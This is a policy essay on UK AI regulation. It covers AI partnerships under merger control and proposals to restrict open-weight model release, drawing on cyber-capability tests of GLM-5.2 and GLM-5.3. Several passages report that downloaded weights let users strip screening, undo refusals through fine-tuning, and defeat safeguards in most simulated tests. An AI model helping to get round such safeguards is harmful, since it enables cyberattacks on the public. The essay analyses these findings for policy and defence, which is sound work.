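Startups that want to train large models usually need a big company's money or processors. Between December 2023 and 2025, the CMA opened five merger investigations into partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies, according to the law firm Weil. The last, into Microsoft and OpenAI, took 15 months, and the CMA found that it had no jurisdiction. Tech Monitor counts six investigations and reports that five of the deals did not qualify for a full inquiry. The CMA can review a deal only if one company gains at least material influence over another, and an investment combined with a cloud contract may fall short of that.

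In a late 2025 Startup Coalition paper, Ali defended AI partnerships. She argued that few startups could assemble the computing power, data and specialists needed for large models, that government could not fill the gap, and that partnerships gave startups capital, processors and a quicker route to customers. She thought the CMA was anxious not to repeat its slowness in earlier digital markets and risked "misinterpreting the nuanced dynamics of the nascent AI ecosystem", and that companies were choosing unusual deal structures to reduce the regulatory risk. She welcomed the CMA's new commitment to pace, predictability, proportionality and process, but said some of the changes needed legislation.

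The government was already pushing in the same direction. In January 2025 ministers told regulators to make "pro-business decisions", and soon afterwards they appointed Doug Gurr, a former manager of Amazon UK, as the CMA's interim chair, according to WilmerHale's *UK Merger Control in 2024/25* (2025). One of the CMA's AI investigations had concerned Amazon's deal with Anthropic. Gurr's appointment should concern anyone worried about regulatory capture by closed developers and their backers, though it does not show that Amazon influenced the CMA.

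In the Balanced Economy Project's *Civil society submission to the UK's CMA on dangerous AI partnerships*, civil society groups said that large companies were using partnerships to bring challengers "into their fold (and under their control)". The International Center for Law & Economics agrees with Ali, arguing in *AI Partnerships and Competition* that the deals frequently help competition and that there is little evidence of harm. Josef Drexl and Daria Kim take a middle position in the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *The Dilemma of AI Alliances* (2025), accepting that alliances can be efficient but warning that they may discourage rival innovation. Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, which the CMA decided not to pursue, could support either side, because Microsoft's backing may help Mistral keep publishing open weights or give Microsoft a say in whether it does.

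The best defence of the Coalition's call for both limits on concentrated power and lighter merger control is that the two policies act on different companies. Rules on bundling and licensing restrain the incumbent, while a blocked deal may deprive a challenger of the money it needs to compete. Investors may also put less into startups if they expect regulators to prevent a sale. The Startup Coalition made a version of this argument in an earlier paper on digital competition, asking authorities to take a more generous view of mergers among challengers to large incumbents. Open weights strengthen the argument, because a startup that takes a cloud company's money can still build on a model the cloud company does not own.

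That answer works well for a merger between two challengers, but less well for the deals Ali was defending, in which the other party is the incumbent. Founders and investors gain from such a deal, while the harm from a weaker rival falls on customers and on startups that do not exist yet, neither of which belongs to a lobby. The Coalition could meet the objection by accepting close scrutiny of deals that give a large company exclusive rights or a say in a startup's decisions, and asking for speed on the rest. Its own evidence to the CMA on business software supports this approach. It said that "a remedy that arrives late arrives weakened", which is also the usual reason for examining a merger before it happens.

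## Proposals to restrict model release on safety grounds

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban an account, repair a safeguard that someone has bypassed, or withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can do none of these things to the copies other people hold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) tests models for dangerous abilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the risk of misuse from openly releasing such models as "persistent and irreversible".

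Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and closed developers can also screen what users ask and what the model answers. Someone who runs downloaded weights can leave out the screening and can often undo the refusals with further training. Users may also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, cites research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning weakened safeguards and standard tests often missed the change. Licences are also hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but people in China allegedly used them for military purposes.

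Once a developer publishes a dangerous model, nobody can take it back. A safe model that a regulator wrongly holds back can still be published later, though startups lose some months of use. This difference is a good reason for caution when the possible harm is very large, but it doesn't establish how large the harm must be to justify holding a model back.

### Evidence from GLM-5.2 and recent attacks

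In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model under the MIT licence. Two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, found that it matched leading American models at discovering software vulnerabilities and investigating attacks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In *Alert*, Sivesind (2026) compared GLM-5.2's bug-finding with that of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had judged too dangerous for general release.

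The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ranked GLM-5.2 lower. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a test that gives a model a known flaw in the code behind the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an attack the model can build. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 57% for an early version of Mythos and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, which was on public sale. Turning a flaw into a working attack is a different skill from finding one, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

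AISI compared open models with older closed ones. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025, open models were six to ten months behind. No one was defending the simulated network, so the second test is weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected companies.

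Evidence from real attacks came later, in November, when the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC as saying that AI had made attacks faster and cheaper, largely because attackers could combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers supply illicit access to models, so some of the attacks might have happened without open weights. The agency also said that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, which suggests that the misuse so far is ordinary cybercrime made cheaper by AI.

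### What the proposals would require of an open developer

Under a licensing system, a developer would need a regulator's approval before it published a model. A closed developer could promise to monitor its users in return for approval, but an open developer could not, so the regulator would have to assess how an open model would behave with its safeguards removed. That standard could amount to a ban on very capable open models. An understaffed regulator could also delay a release for months without rejecting it.

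Mandatory testing is a milder restriction if the developer may publish the model once it passes. The law could apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which a developer can calculate in advance, but a small, well-trained model might be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. A threshold based on capability would reflect the danger more directly, but somebody would have to test each model to find out whether the law covered it. For open weights, the tests would also have to include attempts to remove the safeguards. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place and warned that its safeguard results therefore gave only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

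Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, with more openness for models that developers can show to be safer. Most models could stay open. Institutes such as AISI would help set the thresholds and tests. If a frontier model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer might give the weights only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank controls access to its health data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a protected environment without holding the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

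The middle tiers would be of limited use to a startup. Without the weights, it could not keep a model running after the supplier withdrew it, and vetting designed for scientists might exclude companies. Restricted access can also be short-lived. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai gave GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, only to selected security partners. By mid-September CAISI was assessing it as an open-weight model, so the partners seem to have had about a month's head start.

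Developer liability would work through the courts. If the law made developers pay for harm that later users caused, a closed developer could reduce its risk by monitoring customers, while an open developer could face claims for years over copies it knew nothing about. A narrower rule could hold developers liable only if they had failed to test the model properly or had ignored the results. Victims would still have trouble proving which model an attacker used, or collecting damages from a developer in Beijing.

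As British law, all four would have little hold on the strongest open weights, which come from abroad.

### The ControlAI campaign

The best-supported British campaign for AI legislation is less specific than any of these proposals. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but does not mention open weights. More than 100 parliamentarians support it, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that more than 125 lawmakers backed the campaign by July 2026.

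ControlAI, a non-profit, goes further than the statement in wanting to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Supporters of the statement have not necessarily agreed to that, or to restrictions on open models. They include Tim Clement-Jones, the peer who favours open-source AI, and the former AI minister Viscount Camrose. One of the campaign's leaders, the Labour peer Luciana Berger, told Ahmed that Britain was "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models" and that she wanted serious investment in British ones. Many supporters of open weights also object to this reliance.

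ControlAI has drafted a bill, which it calls "surgical", and presented it to the prime minister's office. The campaign also wants an independent watchdog and minimum safety testing, according to Particle.news' *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Urge Binding Controls on Frontier AI*. A developer of open-weight models could meet a duty to test a model but could not meet a duty to keep control of it after release.

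In 2026 ControlAI also advised on an amendment that would let the government order UK data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs supported the amendment. Such a power could stop an open model running in a UK data centre, along with every other service there. It could not stop a copy running on an office computer or a server abroad.

Restrictions on open weights may often be a by-product of other safety policies. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander observed that most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral on the subject. A few had proposed policies incompatible with open weights, but they treated this as collateral damage.

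### Which proposals would reach a startup that only fine-tunes

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as CARE (2025), a Christian charity, noted. A law limited to those companies would cover few, if any, British startups. A broader law's effect on a startup would depend on whether it published the weights of its fine-tuned model.

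| Proposal | Startup keeps its fine-tuned model private | Startup publishes its fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing before release | Indirect: fewer new models to download | May need a licence of its own |
| Testing above a threshold | Exempt if the law covers only releases | Depends on how the law counts computing power or capability |
| Release in tiers | May lose access to the strongest models | May have to follow the original model's tier |
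| Developer liability | Possible claims over harm its own product causes | Possible claims over other people's use as well |

How a law counts computing power could matter more than the threshold itself. Engineers commonly estimate training compute as six operations per weight for each token of text. TLC LIVE, for example, fine-tuned 8 billion weights on 550,000 minutes of transcribed teaching. At an assumed 150 words a minute, that is about 110 million tokens, so one pass through the data would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations (6 × 8 billion × 110 million). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, nearly two million times as many.

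However, a startup that fine-tuned a very large model could cross the threshold on its first run if a British law added the computing power used to train the original model to the startup's own. The European Commission's guidelines largely avoid this by generally treating a company that modifies a model as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A capability threshold would need a similar rule, or a startup might have to repeat expensive tests on a model it had barely changed.

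### Counting only marginal risk

Defenders of open models argue that regulators should count only marginal risk, the harm that an open release adds to what people could already do with closed models, earlier open models and other tools. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, blocking the release deprives startups of a model without protecting anyone. Kimi K2.7, an existing open model, could also find the flaws that led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. An article in Lawfare argues that open models are already extremely useful for some kinds of attack, so organisations should prepare for them.

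Small increases in risk add up over successive releases. Suppose cyberattacks cost a country £100 million a year and each new open model raises that cost by 10%. After ten releases, the annual cost is about £259 million. Each model also becomes part of the baseline for the next, which makes the next one easier to justify. A regulator could instead compare every release with what was available on a fixed date, but it would eventually block models for abilities that everyone already had.

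A closed model with similar abilities is also a poor baseline if its safeguards work. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their conclusion fits other evidence. The security company Irregular got its best result yet from an openly available model when GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Regulators are right to measure marginal risk, but they should compare each new release with what attackers can actually use and track the cumulative risk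 across releases.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Another reply is that the law should punish harmful uses rather than restrict models. Hacking is a crime whichever model the hacker uses, and a regulator can set rules for AI in a bank or hospital whether or not the weights are public. This approach suits startups, since a company making a maths tutor would have duties relevant to tutoring and would not be treated as a possible weapons supplier.

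Regulating how people use AI models works when the authorities can find the user. They can easily find a bank, but someone who runs an open model on a private machine may leave no record with any provider, and may live in a country that will not help British police. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of the AI hacking tools the NCSC identified, and few of those groups will fear a British prosecution.

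Alexander's post still offers a reason to wait. He expects criminals to do serious damage with open models before they can do catastrophic damage, and governments to react quickly once they do. Opposing open weights now would therefore use up political support that safety advocates need for other risks. He acknowledges the best counterargument, which concerns biological weapons. Attempts at bioterrorism are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might never be a smaller attack to serve as a warning. A ban passed after the first disaster also would not remove the weights that people had already downloaded. Waiting is a reasonable policy for fraud and hacking, where early harm is visible and limited, but a poor one for threats that might begin with a mass-casualty attack.

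### Defence and outside inspection

Open models also help defenders. A company can run one on its own network to look for weaknesses without sending its code to a supplier. The NCSC judged in an earlier assessment that capable open-source models would probably make it easier to build tools for both defence and attack. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders.

Attackers may gain more than defenders at first. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely. He thought automated defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. Closed models can give defenders a head start that an open release cannot. Before general release, Anthropic gave selected defenders an early version of Mythos, and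 they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The drawback for a startup is that the developer chooses who gets this protection.

The argument that open weights allow inspection is stronger. Researchers with the weights can study a model's internal workings and repeat one another's tests, and AISI says some of its own safety research needs this access. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without asking Z.ai. Closed developers also give governments more access than ordinary customers get, and CAISI has tested American models with some of their safeguards switched off, but independent academics rarely get such access. However, a release cannot be undone if later inspection finds a problem. CAISI's report is dated 22 days after GLM-5.2 came out, by which time anyone who wanted a copy could have one. A law could get most of the benefits of both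 inspection and restriction by giving outside testers the weights first and allowing publication if they found nothing alarming.

### Small developers and Mozilla's case for inclusion

Exempting small developers would address the complaint that only large companies can afford compliance, and would protect startups such as Locai Labs that publish their own fine-tuned models. But a company's size is a poor indicator of how dangerous its models are. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, or about £79 million, so an exemption for companies with revenue below £100 million could have covered the developer of GLM-5.2. An exemption for low-risk models makes more sense, especially if AISI tested borderline models for free.

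Hallas took no position on any of these restrictions in his 2023 statement on AI safety, and the Coalition did not ask for an exemption for open models in its June 2026 evidence to MPs.

In January 2025, when the government still expected to introduce an AI bill, Mozilla's head of UK policy, Camilla de Coverly Veale, argued in *Open-source is the secret sauce that will power the future of AI* that the bill should make provision for open-source developers. If it set rules for closed models and left "basic questions such as liability unanswered" for open ones, she wrote, closed models would gain a "massive competitive advantage". A company buying an AI product wants to know who pays if it goes wrong. If liability is clear only for closed models, a cautious buyer will choose a product built on one, and a startup selling a product built on an open model may lose the sale.

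Her argument usefully corrects the idea that open models always benefit from exemption, but clear rules can still be too burdensome. A law that made open developers liable for everything users did would end the uncertainty, though it would probably also end much open publishing. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is more workable. According to Özcan and colleagues, developers cannot easily monitor open models after release, so the code instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model. A British bill could include open developers on similar terms and specify how far meeting those terms limits their liability.
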